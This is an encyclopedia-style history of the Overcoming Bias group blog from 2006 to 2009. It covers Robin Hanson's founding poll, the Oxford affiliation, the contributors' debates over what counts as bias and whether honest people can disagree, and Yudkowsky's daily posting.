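# The founding and group-blog years of Overcoming Bias, 2006 to 2009

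## Starting the blog in November 2006 with Oxford's support

Overcoming Bias is a blog about how people can form truer beliefs when their own minds mislead them. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University in Virginia, started it on 20 November 2006 with a group of academics and futurists. The title refers to cognitive bias, a systematic tendency of the mind to err in one direction, as when people are surer of their opinions than their record warrants, though the blog's writers soon disagreed over the exact definition. A few dozen people wrote for the blog in its first years, but its *About* page credits most of the posts to Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky. In early 2009 Yudkowsky moved to a new site, Less Wrong, and Overcoming Bias became Hanson's own blog.

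In its early years the blog also carried the name of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had founded in 2005. Hanson seems to have taken the initiative, though, and the blog probably goes back to a question he asked his friends in the summer of that year.

### Hanson's plans after tenure

Hanson came to economics after taking master's degrees in physics and the philosophy of science at the University of Chicago and spending nine years on research into artificial intelligence, statistics and hypertext, partly at Lockheed and NASA. He finished a doctorate in social science at Caltech in 1997. In a short autobiography that the blog Midas Oracle reposted under the title *Robin Hanson*, he calls prediction markets the best idea to come out of his hobby of designing institutions. Traders in these markets bet on future events, and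 the prices serve as forecasts. If a contract that pays one dollar if an event happens trades at 30 cents, the traders put the chance at about 30%. One of his projects, the Policy Analysis Market for the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, caused a controversy in the press in 2003, and senators denounced him. Hanson says that his colleagues liked being able to point to the denunciations, and that the affair tipped his 2005 tenure decision in his favour.

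Hanson now had to choose what to do with his freedom. He wrote a paragraph on each of ten possible projects and emailed the list to friends, family and associates. He sent the first emails on 9 June and received the last of 56 replies on 15 July, and he published the email and the results (Hanson, 2005). The options included a book on how little medicine helps people at the margin, a real-money betting market on some area of public policy, and a project in quantum physics that he gave perhaps a 25% chance of proving right. He turned each reply into a number between zero and one for every option, then scored the options in four ways. The first counted everybody equally, and the second gave different weights to groups such as students, professors and relatives. The third gave more weight to people whose advice correlated with the second score, and the fourth to people whose advice correlated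 with the fourth score itself.

| Project | Equal weights | Weights by kind of adviser | Weights by fit with second score | Weights by fit with fourth score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Book on disagreement | 25.7 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 19.6 |
| Book on idea futures | 22.9 | 20.2 | 11.4 | 14.7 |
| Decision market on a policy area | 17.1 | 14.4 | 7.6 | 10.5 |
| Software for combinatorial betting | 14.8 | 11.3 | 5.2 | 7.1 |
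| Papers and book on uploads | 11.5 | 9.1 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

"Idea futures" was Hanson's older name for prediction markets, and uploads are human minds copied into computers. The book on disagreement was to grow out of "Are Disagreements Honest?", his earlier work on whether people who keep disagreeing are really after the truth. The proposed book came first on all four scores, leading the book on idea futures by between 8% and 12% on three of them and by a third on the fourth. Hanson announced in *The Wisdom of Your Crowd* (2005), a guest post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, that he would write the book on disagreement, and admitted that some of his advisers were miffed to learn how many others he had asked.

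When Econlib (2005), another economics blog, reported the experiment, a reader objected that people who give advice bear none of the risk of following it. Hanson answered that he had asked people who cared enough about him to give the question some thought and who knew relevant things he did not.

When the blog opened, Chris Masse made a more pointed complaint in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*. Masse, who ran Midas Oracle and had received Hanson's email, argued that Hanson had slanted the poll. The paragraph on the disagreement book included the sentence "I've been telling people this is my plan", so Masse was not surprised that this option won. With an unbiased poll, he wrote, Hanson would have been opening a group blog on prediction markets.

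The email gives Masse some support. Hanson also described the disagreement book as fun and free of real competition, and warned that somebody else was ahead of him with a book on idea futures and that he would not learn much from writing one. But he also doubted that a book on disagreement would change much in the world, and noted that he was most famous for idea futures. A small influence could have decided the result, because the gap on the equal-weights score was 2.8. If that score is a simple total, as its size suggests, three of the 56 advisers changing from a full no to a full yes would account for the gap. It is impossible to tell from the scores whether the sentence swayed three people.

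Masse also assumed that the blog grew out of the book. Hanson is less specific in his autobiography, where he writes that tenure allowed him to keep up a diverse research agenda and to start blogging. Still, the book's subject carried over to the blog, which within three weeks of its launch had posts called "Beware of Disagreeing with Lewis", "Reasonable Disagreement" and "Agreeing to Agree", each by a different author. Hanson's university biography, *Robin D. Hanson*, does not mention the book but lists two later titles, including *The Age of Em* (2016), which is about uploads, the subject that had come fifth.

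### The launch

Hanson's first post was titled "How To Join". LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias* summarizes it as an account of the blog and how to contribute. The undated introductory statement on Overcoming Bias fits that description and may be the same text or a later version of it. At least the first two paragraphs of the statement date from the launch, because a blogger copied them three days later in *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006).

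The statement opens with the question of how we can better believe what is true, and gives two reasons why gathering more information is not enough. Our minds distort our beliefs, through overconfidence and wishful thinking among other things. Worse, we tend to think we have already noticed and corrected for the distortion. Hanson proposed spending a little less effort on each particular topic and a little more on the general topic of how to be less biased. He suggested discussing patterns of self-deception, statistical tools, aids to computing and gathering data, and social institutions that might discourage bias. Other topics were welcome insofar as they illustrated an important bias. Anyone could comment on most posts, but posting was restricted, and people who wanted to post had to send Hanson a link to a thoughtful essay on the subject.

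Masse called the new site a group blog but reported that Hanson preferred "forum". To Hanson, a blog suggested people who share the work of writing for an outside readership, whereas the members of a forum mainly talk to each other and do not mind if others listen or join in. The introductory statement uses "forum" three times and never uses "blog". Even so, readers were calling the site a blog within the week, and the About page now describes the early Overcoming Bias as a group blog.

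A strip of John William Waterhouse's 1891 painting *Ulysses and the Sirens* ran across the top of the page. Masse could not see what it had to do with bias, and wondered whether it alluded to a story that Hanson had quoted in 2005 from Dava Sobel's book *Longitude*. In the story, a sailor in an English fleet kept his own reckoning of its position, which the navy forbade. When he warned the officers of the danger, the admiral hanged him for mutiny. The ships then struck the Scilly Isles, and two thousand men died. Hanson had compared this with his experience as a consultant on prediction markets, where managers often showed surprisingly little interest in better forecasts.

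The guess was wrong, but it shows one of the things that drew Hanson to the subject. He explained in a comment that the picture shows Ulysses, bound to the mast, listening to the Sirens, while the crew have plugged their ears "to avoid the severely biased Siren Song". In Homer's story, Ulysses has the crew tie him up beforehand because he knows he will not be able to trust himself once he hears the singing. Like the social institutions in Hanson's statement, this remedy relies on an arrangement rather than on willpower.

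Yudkowsky's first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", appeared on the third day and proposed that people can train their minds much as they train their muscles. He worked at the Singularity Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A participant in a later online discussion of the institute, *How are you going to address the perceived and actual lack of rigor …*, judged that Yudkowsky had done a disproportionate share of its research on how to build a safe AI, and that he spent years on Overcoming Bias and its successor partly to recruit more people for the work. He thus had his own reason for joining the blog, unrelated to Hanson's poll.

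### What the Oxford link consisted of

FHI was new and small. James Martin, a futurist and philanthropist, had provided its first money through the Oxford school that then bore his name, and the university initially set FHI up for three years. The school's direct funding ended in 2012, according to the Oxford Martin School's page *The Future of Humanity Institute*. Anders Sandberg, one of FHI's first researchers, wrote its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), when it closed. He recalls that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides the director in its early years, and that its work gradually settled on three interests: technologies that could change the human condition, catastrophic risks, and how to think well about such uncertain matters. The last of these is close to the subject of Hanson's blog.

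Hanson became a research associate of FHI at about the time he started blogging, apparently without pay. Research associates drew no salary, according to FHI's annual report for 2008–09, which Kaj_Sotala (2011) cited in the comments on *SIAI vs. FHI achievements, 2008-2010*, a comparison of FHI with the Singularity Institute. Carl Shulman, who was on the blog's early list of contributors, added that as far as he knew Hanson's pay came from George Mason.

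Several Oxford philosophers and scientists joined as authors. The *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute*, a chronology compiled from public records, reproduces one of the earliest lists of contributors, whose 21 names include Bostrom, Sandberg, Rebecca Roache, Nicholas Shackel and Guy Kahane. Not all five were FHI staff at the launch. Shackel joined the institute in December 2006, and the James Martin 21st Century School's *BEP Newsletter* (2006) from November suggests that Kahane belonged to a sister programme on the ethics of the new biosciences. The group wrote little at first. Of the 48 posts that LessWrong lists up to 14 December, Bostrom and Kahane wrote two each and Shackel one. Still, they shared an interest with Hanson. In June 2007 Shackel organised an FHI conference on Bayesian approaches to agreement, the subject of the book that Hanson had meant to write.

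Bostrom also used the blog to try out unfinished work. On 1 January 2009 he posted a proposal for people who are unsure which moral theory is correct. In his "parliamentary model", each theory gets delegates in an imaginary parliament in proportion to the probability that a person assigns it. The delegates bargain and vote, and the person acts on the outcome. Delegates of an improbable theory can still prevail on the issues that matter most to them by giving way on others. Somebody who gives egoism a 90% probability and maximising total happiness 10% would therefore live mostly for themselves but might donate part of their income to research on existential risks.

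Bostrom (2009), in *Moral uncertainty*, presented this as a metaphor that he and his colleague Toby Ord had come up with while working on a paper. He did not think it was exactly correct, called it somewhat under-determined, and ended by asking readers for improvements. A saved copy of the post shows 71 comments. Philosophers later took the suggestion seriously, and *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty* (2024), an article in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy*, starts from it.

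Readers who saw these names generally took the blog for an Oxford product. Three days after the launch, the blogger who copied out the statement of aims called it part of FHI. *Overcoming Bias* (2007), a post on the blog POSIWID, said that FHI hosted the blog, and in October 2008 the blogger nameandnature (2008) introduced it as FHI's blog. Years later, LessWrong's *Future of Humanity Institute* page used the weaker term "affiliate" for FHI. Sandberg, writing from inside the institute, counts the blog's launch as a notable piece of FHI's outreach.

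The people who ran Overcoming Bias had encouraged this reading. They wrote in their introductory statement that the forum "is brought to you by" FHI, then added that neither FHI nor Oxford endorses the views in it. The About page, which dates from 2013 or later, describes a looser connection. It mentions several "supporting" organisations, none of which paid the authors to blog or necessarily agreed with them.

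These accounts are compatible if "support" meant a name, some authors and an affiliation for Hanson. The bloggers who wrote "part of" or "hosted by" were probably paraphrasing the blog's own wording, so they are weak evidence of any further support. Sandberg is the best-informed source on the Oxford side, but he warns that his history is one member's perspective, and a young institute on a three-year grant had good reason to count a popular blog among its achievements. None of the accounts mentions money for the blog or an editor in Oxford, and would-be authors applied to Hanson at his George Mason address. The statement that nobody paid the authors to blog needs a small qualification, since Bostrom, Sandberg and Roache held paid jobs at FHI and may well have written some posts in working hours. When Kaj_Sotala asked in 2011 what FHI had contributed to Less Wrong, Shulman listed an endorsement,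 a link and Hanson's unpaid writing on Overcoming Bias.

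## Deciding what counted as bias and why to fight it

Hanson's introductory statement proposed spending a little less effort on each topic and a little more on being less biased in general. This strategy makes sense only if some errors have causes that recur from topic to topic. Somebody who overrates their own judgement will probably do so about shares, politics and their marriage, and a single correction could improve all three. The strategy also requires people to find such errors in themselves, but a review by the psychologist Emily Pronin (2006), which went online eight days after the blog opened, described broad evidence that people see bias much more in others than in themselves. *Overcoming Bias*, a March 2007 post on the blog POSIWID, saw the same tendency in the group blog's contributors, complaining that they promised remedies but tended to write about causes, and about other people's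 biases.

The contributors also had to settle what they meant by bias, and within a week of the launch three of them had given different answers.

### Three definitions

Bostrom opened the discussion on 25 November 2006 with *What exactly is bias?* Hanson had remarked in passing that bias is just avoidable systematic error, and Bostrom tested this definition on the example of a woman who rates herself above average in most respects without much evidence. If she has never heard of overconfidence, she can avoid the error only in the sense that she could learn about it. By that standard, Socrates would count as biased because he knew no evolutionary theory. If she has heard of overconfidence but cannot get rid of the illusion, her error is unavoidable, yet Bostrom would still call it a bias. He tentatively proposed that a bias is a non-rational factor that systematically pushes a person's beliefs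 about some subject in one direction. On this definition, the woman is biased even if she really is above average, as long as she thinks so only because of a mechanism that evolved to impress others.

Bostrom revised his definition in response to comments on Overcoming Bias. A commenter named Paul, presumably the contributor Paul Gowder, asked why a bias needs a direction, since people might pick beliefs at random in order to look decisive. Bostrom conceded the point, but he did not want to call people biased for lacking time or interest. He now suggested that a bias is a factor that systematically shapes beliefs and whose function is neither accuracy nor saving intellectual resources. Hanson wondered whether it is bias or good management of resources when people think too well of their friends so that the friends like them and pass on useful information. Shackel preferred to define bias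 in terms of systematically irrational belief, and counted it as irrational not to gather evidence that would be worth the effort. Bostrom replied with the case of Bob, who is too lazy to investigate much but is exactly as confident as his evidence warrants. Bostrom did not think Bob's fault was bias.

Hanson gave his answer on 26 November in *To the barricades! Against … what exactly?* He argued that human minds form beliefs not only to be accurate but also to make other people like and respect us, which often leads to error. He proposed that the blog should usually take "bias" to mean "cheaply avoidable error", and more precisely error that people can avoid especially easily if they give up those other benefits. His example was overconfidence, since thinking better of ourselves gets others to think better of us. We can correct for this by remembering to be more modest and by encouraging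 modesty in each other, and people who can bear to be less admired will find that easier than studying their own abilities in detail.

This definition excludes some of Bostrom's cases. The woman who cannot shake off her illusion has no easy way to avoid it, and the woman who is right about herself makes no error. A reader asked what to call avoidable errors that take a lot of effort to avoid, why those were acceptable, and whether it would be simpler to aim for fewer errors and start where effort helps most. Hanson told Hal Finney, a software developer who wrote more of the early posts than anyone but Hanson, that "Overcoming Error" would have been a cleaner name, but that he kept "bias" because it better conveyed why he expected the effort to succeed.

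Yudkowsky's post *… What's a Bias, Again?* followed on 26 November, according to LessWrong's page *Overcoming Bias*, or on the 27th, according to a later LessWrong rerun. He thought it was backwards to start by asking for a definition. People who want the truth run into obstacles, such as missing information or too little computing power. Many other obstacles seem to come from the shape of our mental machinery, and he called these biases. He wrote that there might be no better way to explain the term than to point to overconfidence and a few other examples and say "Stuff like that." Someone just beginning to study fire, he argued, does better to point to a campfire than to define fire as the release of phlogiston.

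Yudkowsky also disagreed with Hanson about how easily biases can be corrected, since they may be hard or impossible to correct. The woman with the stubborn illusion is therefore biased by his definition, as she is by Bostrom's. But if she thinks highly of herself only because her parents taught her to, he would call this a mistake rather than a bias, because the error comes from something she learned and not from mental machinery that all humans share. One reader asked whether there is a clear difference between the shape of that machinery and its limited power. Hanson commented on Overcoming Bias that an exact definition seemed "damn hard" and that he would concentrate on concrete examples and remedies.

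That was a reasonable place to stop, because ordinary overconfidence is a bias on all three accounts, and the contributors could write about it without agreeing on the rest. Hanson's definition explains why a group of amateurs might succeed where others fail, which is that they are willing to accept social consequences, but only by leaving out the hardest biases.

### Whether the truth is worth it

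In *Why Truth?*, from the same days, Yudkowsky gave three reasons for seeking truth: curiosity, usefulness and morality. Someone building an airplane needs to know some aerodynamics, and if the airplane falls out of the sky, the builder learns that their thinking was wrong. Curiosity alone provides no such check, and people satisfied it for thousands of years with campfire tales of gods and heroes. The moral reason is the belief that seeking truth is noble or a duty. Yudkowsky distrusted it because people who learn rationality as a duty tend to copy a popular image of it, like Mr. Spock in *Star Trek*, who is always calm and states the odds to four digits when they are wildly off. When such people get the wrong answer, they protest that they followed the rules instead of learning from the mistake.

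Other contributors asked whether bias might do some good. Gowder listed four possible benefits on 28 November in *(In)cautious defense of bias*. Random errors might lead to truths that accepted methods cannot reach. One biased view might break the dominance of another, as Luther's may have done to the Catholic church's. Some false beliefs, such as the belief that people are generally altruistic, might come true if enough people held them. And, as John Stuart Mill argued, people sharpen their understanding by refuting errors. A commenter raised an objection that applies only to the first benefit. Choosing a few beliefs at random, the commenter argued, produces variance, which is scatter without a direction, and a random number generator is one of the worst ways to find a target as small as the truth.

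Adrian Tschoegl, another contributor, gave a better example of a useful error that does have a direction. He posted it in March 2007 and later repeated it in a comment on Econlib (2007). As an infantry officer he had learned that soldiers walking through a wood towards a point on a road should aim well to the left of it. If they aim straight at it, small errors add up on the way, and when they reach the road they will not know which way to turn. If they aim left, they know that the point is on their right. The soldiers know about the error and correct for it at the end, which people fail to do with overconfidence.

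Kahane raised a harder problem on 2 December in "Bias, Well-Being, and the Placebo Effect". He cited the psychologists Taylor and Brown, who found in a 1988 survey of experiments that flattering illusions are normal and seem to promote well-being, and that only depressive people are largely free of them. In the discussion on the blog, he argued that morality may require people to sacrifice their own good, but that they need not do so for true beliefs, which have to benefit them in some way.

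Yudkowsky answered that the happiness of the deluded may be real but is fragile, because one decision not to see a doctor can end it. He added that people who keep improving their thinking might end up happier still. But he admitted that the discussion made him morally indignant and that truth was a "sacred" value to him, which is close to the motive he had just warned against. Carl Shulman pointed out that overconfident people may earn more but also lose money by trading shares too much.

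Hanson shared the feeling and had written that he was horrified to find that his mind lied to him constantly. He compared himself to a person with an unusual dislike of bugs, who would rather hunt down the nests in the house than pretend they are not there. Unlike Yudkowsky, he hesitated to recommend this to everybody, because he thought evolution had probably given most people about the right amount of bias, at least for their ancestors' surroundings. Yudkowsky objected that evolution selects for having children, not for happiness. This is a good reply to the evolutionary argument, but it does not answer Kahane, whose evidence was about happiness itself.

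Hanson also conceded that he could not watch for bias everywhere all the time and would focus on some areas, as one might watch the bed and the kitchen most closely in a house. Years later he turned this into general advice that differed noticeably from the 2006 strategy. Slate Star Codex's *CONSTANT VIGILANCE!* (2014) quotes him as telling readers not to present themselves as rationalists in general, because they have only "a very limited budget of rationality".

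Even people who want only accuracy may become less accurate by correcting a bias. In "Seen vs. Unseen Biases", posted on 4 December, Hanson pointed out that a bias we notice may be cancelling out one we do not. Suppose a hidden bias raises somebody's estimate by 10 and a visible one lowers it by 8. The estimate is 2 too high, and correcting only the visible bias would make it 10 too high.

Hanson warned against using this as an excuse, and the same numbers show why. Suppose the hidden bias is as likely to be −10 as +10. Without the correction, the person will be off by either 2 or 18, and with it by 10 in both cases. The average error is the same, but the correction removes the risk of being off by 18. People would need some evidence that the hidden bias points the other way to have a good reason for leaving the visible one alone.

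### Whether honest people can disagree

Hanson's main example of a bias was disagreement. In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), Cowen and Hanson had argued that most people who keep disagreeing are not really seeking the truth. They thanked Bostrom, Finney and Yudkowsky for their help. Yudkowsky described the dispute as a long-running one between himself and Hanson.

In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that if two people have the same priors, and their posteriors for an event are common knowledge, then those posteriors are equal. A prior is the probability a person gives to something before seeing any evidence, and a posterior is the probability afterwards. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's posterior, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end. The theorem also assumes that both are perfect Bayesians, who revise their probabilities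 exactly as the mathematics requires. Such people cannot agree to disagree, even if they have seen different evidence and never tell each other what it was. Aaronson later showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that they can also reach agreement in a conversation of reasonable length.

Finney illustrated this with an example in the comments. Two coins are tossed, and both land heads. One is fair, and everybody knows that the other lands heads 60% of the time. Ann sees only the unfair coin, so she says the chance of two heads is 50%. Bob sees only the fair one and says 60%. Either of them would have said zero after seeing tails, so each can work out that the other saw heads, and both go to 100%. They reach agreement by learning from each other's opinions rather than by compromising.

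Yudkowsky's post "The Modesty Argument", published on Overcoming Bias on 10 December 2006, is about what two real people should do when they have explained their reasons and still disagree about a simple fact. According to the argument, which he stated in order to resist it, each should treat the other's continued disagreement as evidence and move towards the other's estimate until they agree.

Yudkowsky granted that averaging improves the group's accuracy. A common score for a forecast is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true outcome, and scores closer to zero are better. If one person gives a true claim 90% and another gives it 10%, they score −0.11 and −2.30, or −1.20 on average. If both move to 50%, both score −0.69. The pair's average improves, but the person who was right scores worse. For Yudkowsky, rationality is about an individual working out whether something is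 actually true, and compromising for the good of the group is a kind of altruism. He would not assign 50% to evolution just because a creationist offered to do the same.

He also thought the argument confused cause and effect. Accurate maps of a city agree with one another, but drawing five matching maps at home does not make them accurate. Aumann's Bayesians agree because each of them is trying to be right.

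The obvious objection is that the creationist can say all this too. Yudkowsky answered that dreamers may think they are awake, but this gives people who are awake no reason to doubt it. He had in mind a customer who had recently argued his way through five levels of support at the phone company Verizon, where nobody could see the difference between 0.002 dollars and 0.002 cents per kilobyte. Should the customer have begun to doubt his arithmetic? Yudkowsky thought modesty was sometimes a good idea and sometimes not, and that he had to judge case by case. He admitted that he could not fully explain how to resolve the argument.

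Finney was more favourable to the theorem in *Agreeing to Agree*, posted the same day. He acknowledged the loopholes, above all the assumption of common priors, but noted that later results had made them harder to use as an excuse. He observed that people often admit to overconfidence, if ruefully, but many look for exceptions when they learn of this theorem. He had found it useful in daily life, and now recognised that when he remained unpersuaded, he was treating the other person as irrational.

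Hanson, who was travelling, replied some days later that he did not need an exact recipe for agreement to criticise disagreement. If somebody assigns a 30% probability to a claim and 90% to its opposite, we can say that something is wrong without knowing the right numbers. He accepted that one side may sometimes be obviously right, but asked how people can tell when they are in such a case. Feeling obviously right is a very unreliable sign, he argued, and everybody uses this excuse too often; he guessed that customers are usually wrong in disputes with Verizon. Shulman answered that people can look for independent signs, such as a customer's results in mathematics tests, and that how far to trust these signs is largely an empirical question.

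By this point the two sides were closer than the posts suggest. Hanson allowed exceptions, and Yudkowsky was happy to be modest with people he saw as equals. They still differed over who had to produce the evidence. Hanson's demand seems fair for most quarrels, in which both sides feel equally sure. But the customer could meet that demand, because anyone can check the arithmetic. *Modesty in a Disagreeable World*, a follow-up on the blog, concludes that neither Aumann's theorem nor the Modesty Argument offers much practical guidance, since it is not rational to be easily persuaded by everyone.

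### Criticism from other economists

In the summer of 2007 Hanson applied the same reasoning to people's choice of causes. He argued in a short talk that anyone with a cause will meet people who disagree, if only about its importance, and that those people are right more often than one thinks. He concluded that people should reduce their chance of being mistaken before they commit to a cause, so overcoming bias should be their first cause.

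The economist Arnold Kling summarised the argument on Econlib's blog, EconLog, around 21 August (Econlib 2007). He reported that Tyler Cowen, Hanson's colleague and co-author, did not accept it, and added, "Neither do I. But we could be wrong." One reader objected on practical grounds that if reasonable people leave their causes to work on their biases and unreasonable people do not, the unreasonable causes will gain.

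Another reader, Richard Hammer, had once searched Overcoming Bias for a definition of bias and found none. He thought of a bias as a predisposition, and often a necessary one, like the desire to get something done that gets people out of bed. Hanson replied that it matters whether biases are large, and Hammer rightly said that this was not his question. Nine-month-old posts did define bias, but they disagreed with each other. Philosophers have not settled Hammer's point either. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Thomas Kelly's book *Bias* distinguishes a pejorative sense of the word from a neutral one. Berker (2025) disputes the distinction in *Comments on Kelly*.

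Cowen explained himself later that month in "How important is overcoming bias?" on Marginal Revolution. He thought Hanson's view was true but empty, because any complaint can be described as a concern about some error, even the complaint that Hanson cares too much about bias. He noted that a biased estimator is only one of several problems in statistics, along with too little data and lazy researchers. He called the blog one of about a dozen must-reads, but valued it for the opposite of its stated purpose. He saw a select group pushing one unpopular method as far as it would go, and would have renamed it "Reaping the Fruits of Bias".

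Hanson's reply, *Is Overcoming Bias Important?*, sets out the case in seven steps. The decisive steps are that many errors follow stable general trends, that people can find feasible corrections for a good part of them, and that correcting a trend is often easier than correcting individual errors. He concluded that people should be willing to make substantial sacrifices for this work, and said he was claiming no more than that. The argument is a sound answer to the charge of emptiness, because each step could be false, but it no longer supports putting overcoming bias ahead of other causes.

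Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, partly defended him in *What's Worth Overcoming?* Caplan wrote that a bias is an identifiable tendency to make certain kinds of error, so "fight bias" is useful advice, while "fight error" is as uninformative as telling investors to buy low and sell high. He added that less bias does not always lead to better actions, since Nazis with more accurate beliefs about mass murder would have killed more people. Cowen commented on Econlib that bias motivates people, and Hanson asked whether there was any evidence that less biased people lack motivation.

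In September Kling compared the search for truth to a parlour game in which players guess and are told whether they are getting warmer. He thought many biased guesses may bring a player closer than one unbiased guess. Only confirmation bias really worried him, because it makes people hear "warmer" when the answer was "colder". His point is strongest where feedback is quick and clear, which it usually isn't when people choose a cause, Hanson's subject. Yudkowsky was less patient with the critics. In *Human Evil and Muddled Thinking* (2007) he said he was aghast that intelligent people such as Cowen did not think overcoming bias important, and asked whether ideal Bayesians would have tortured witches.

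Hanson warned that people take a deep pleasure in sharing with friends a belief that most others reject, and he called this feeling evil because it poisons the mind. On Econlib in November 2008, Caplan asked whether Hanson should then stop holding Overcoming Bias meet-ups, where people surely enjoyed their common quest and looked down on those who embrace bias. Caplan thought the worry was exaggerated, since a group can also use social pressure against bias. At the economists' lunches at George Mason, anyone who would neither bet on an opinion nor change it lost standing. Several readers objected that Hanson had condemned only the pleasure of disagreeing with outsiders, and Hanson's words support their reading. In 2006 Hanson had proposed that the blog's members help each other by creating norms of modesty.

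## Finding authors, moderating comments and gaining readers

Hanson began by collecting the names of possible contributors. He required an essay from would-be contributors, which could already have appeared elsewhere, according to the introductory statement on Overcoming Bias. One reader thought an essay was an odd test for a site where most posts were short, and asked whether three brief sample posts would do instead. The objection was reasonable, because an essay shows that somebody can think and write, but a blog also needs people who post regularly, and Hanson found few of them.

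### Who was on the list and who wrote

Masse, in *Overcoming Bias dot com = Robin Hanson's group blog on truth discovery*, reported 14 authors at the launch and called five of them "usual suspects" from prediction markets. The early list in the *Timeline of Future of Humanity Institute* already has 21 names. Philosophers were the largest group, including Michael Huemer, Eric Schliesser, Erik Angner and the Oxford philosophers. Like Hanson, the economists Justin Wolfers and Eric Zitzewitz and the computer scientist David Pennock researched prediction markets, and Chris Hibbert and Peter McCluskey shared the interest. Yudkowsky, Finney, Sandberg, Shulman, Patri Friedman and Lee Corbin were futurists of one kind or another. The other two were Gowder, who worked on law and political theory, and the economist David Balan.

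Most of these people wrote little or nothing at first. LessWrong's wiki page *Overcoming Bias* lists 48 posts from 20 November to 14 December 2006. Hanson wrote 24 of them, Finney nine, Yudkowsky five, McCluskey three, and five others the remaining seven. Thirteen of the 21 people on the early list wrote none of these posts, and Tschoegl, who wrote at least one, was not yet on that list. The prediction-market researchers wrote especially little. Five of the 48 posts are plainly about such markets, and all five are by Hanson or McCluskey.

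The wiki's list may be incomplete, but it probably misses very little. In January 2007 Hanson reported on Overcoming Bias that the blog had published 101 posts in its first 50 days. At that rate, it would have published 50 or 51 posts in the 25 days on the list.

A year later, the group's membership had changed more than its size. By December 2007 eight people had written ten or more posts: Hanson, Yudkowsky, Bostrom, Finney, Balan, the mathematician Stuart Armstrong, the statistician Andrew Gelman and the economist James Miller. The last three had joined after the early list was made. Yudkowsky named all eight when he announced that the sidebar would from then on list only contributors with at least three posts. A reader asked whether Mark Miller, who was still listed, had ever posted anything.

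Hanson also tried to influence what the contributors wrote. In *Contributors*, an undated blog post, he described the site as a cross between a group blog and a conversation among experts, and admitted that the mixture might not work. He feared that most readers would leave if they mainly saw formal discussions of epistemology or Bayesian theory. He also thought that people who talked only in generalities could hardly claim to be committed to overcoming bias. He asked the contributors to make half their posts accessible to a wide audience, and to keep them to a screenful or less. When somebody objected that some ideas need more room, Hanson apparently answered that even technical papers have a short abstract, and that nobody starts an ordinary conversation with a fifteen-minute monologue. He added that most ideas can be broken into parts, with one post for each.

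At some point Hanson set up an editorial board, "starting with" himself, Bostrom and Yudkowsky, as he announced on Overcoming Bias. Most contributors could no longer publish directly and needed one board member to approve each draft. The board wanted short posts with a clear thesis and some support, such as a real-life example or a quotation, and gave extra credit for thoughtful conversation among contributors. It would accept controversy but not "flamebait" on side issues. Bostrom's seat gave Oxford a formal part in running the blog, though it is unclear how many drafts he handled. The arrangement presumably did not slow down Hanson or Yudkowsky, who as editors did not have to wait for approval.

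### Yudkowsky's daily posts

In August 2007 Yudkowsky decided to write a post every day. *Why I'm Blooking*, published that September to mark his hundredth post, explains that he suffered from "writer's molasses". A single paper took him four months of full-time work, although he could write most emails about as fast as he could type. He suspected that with formal documents he kept rereading and adjusting old sentences instead of writing new ones. The science fiction author James Hogan had told him that working on a typewriter helped Hogan get more done, because it kept him from tweaking until the second draft.

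With a daily deadline, Yudkowsky watched the clock, tried to finish within an hour, or within three, and began to feel that he had to publish each post instead of perfecting it. Near the end of August he also had to prepare two talks for a conference on the future of AI, and he was sure he would have to stop blogging until the conference was over. He kept blogging, but slept and exercised less.

The dated list that accompanies Yudkowsky (2007), *Positive Bias*, includes eight posts from 16 to 23 August. Several belong together, as their titles suggest. "Hindsight bias" comes before "Hindsight Devalues Science", and "Fake Explanations" is soon followed by "Fake Causality". LessWrong estimates that each post takes two to four minutes to read. In November Yudkowsky wrote 40,965 words of posts, or nearly 1,400 a day, not counting his comments. He calculated that if he could keep this up and use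 even a third of it, he would come close to the output of a professional author.

He wanted to use it in a book. People called a book made from blog posts a "blook", so he called writing one in public "blooking". One reader warned him that Tyler Cowen's latest book, which the reader thought had started as blog posts, was by far his worst. Another replied that the method had worked well for the linguists of Language Log.

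By the spring of 2008 the plan had grown. In *Penguicon & Blook*, Yudkowsky wrote that he would finish the long series on rationality and then perhaps spend a month or two on transhumanism, the idea of using technology to change human nature. He gave himself until August. He would then cut back to four days a week and compile the old posts into ebooks of about 20,000 words, then into a 500-page hardcover. After that he would write a short popular book and look for an agent who thought it could be a bestseller. A reader whose wife was an author warned that publishers might refuse material that had already appeared three times. Yudkowsky answered that he would rewrite more than half of the sentences. Another reader doubted that a book would reach anyone useful who did not already know the blog, and Yudkowsky replied that it might bring in future researchers. Years later a visitor commented,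 "Sorry Michael, Vaporware!" An edited collection of the posts came out as an ebook in 2015.

In a sense Yudkowsky followed Hanson's advice by breaking difficult ideas into parts and giving each part a post. But his posts relied on his earlier ones, while Hanson's usually stood alone. Yudkowsky (2008) calls the material "heavily interdependent", recommends reading it in chronological order and links to a graph of which posts depend on which.

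Regular readers got a lot out of this. One had believed he understood gravity because he could say it was the curvature of space-time. After reading Yudkowsky, he noticed that the phrase did not let him predict anything, and he bought textbooks on general relativity and quantum physics. Newcomers had a harder time. In January 2007, a reader recommended going through the whole blog from the beginning, which then meant about a hundred posts. By the spring of 2008 there were many more, and another reader suspected that newcomers were giving up every day because they had started in the middle of a series.

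In a post for the blog's first anniversary, Hanson said he had wondered for a while whether he should be blogging at all. He found blogging less of a conversation than he had hoped, even among the coauthors, and he was not sure that others would build on ideas put forward in blog posts. He cut back from six posts a week to three, and expected Yudkowsky to keep posting daily for at least a while.

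The same post allows an estimate of the other contributors' output. The blog had averaged a little over two posts a day, or about 15 a week. If it kept that pace in autumn 2007, Hanson's six posts a week and Yudkowsky's seven left about two for everyone else, or 13%. In the blog's first 25 days, the others had written 19 of the 48 posts, or 40%.

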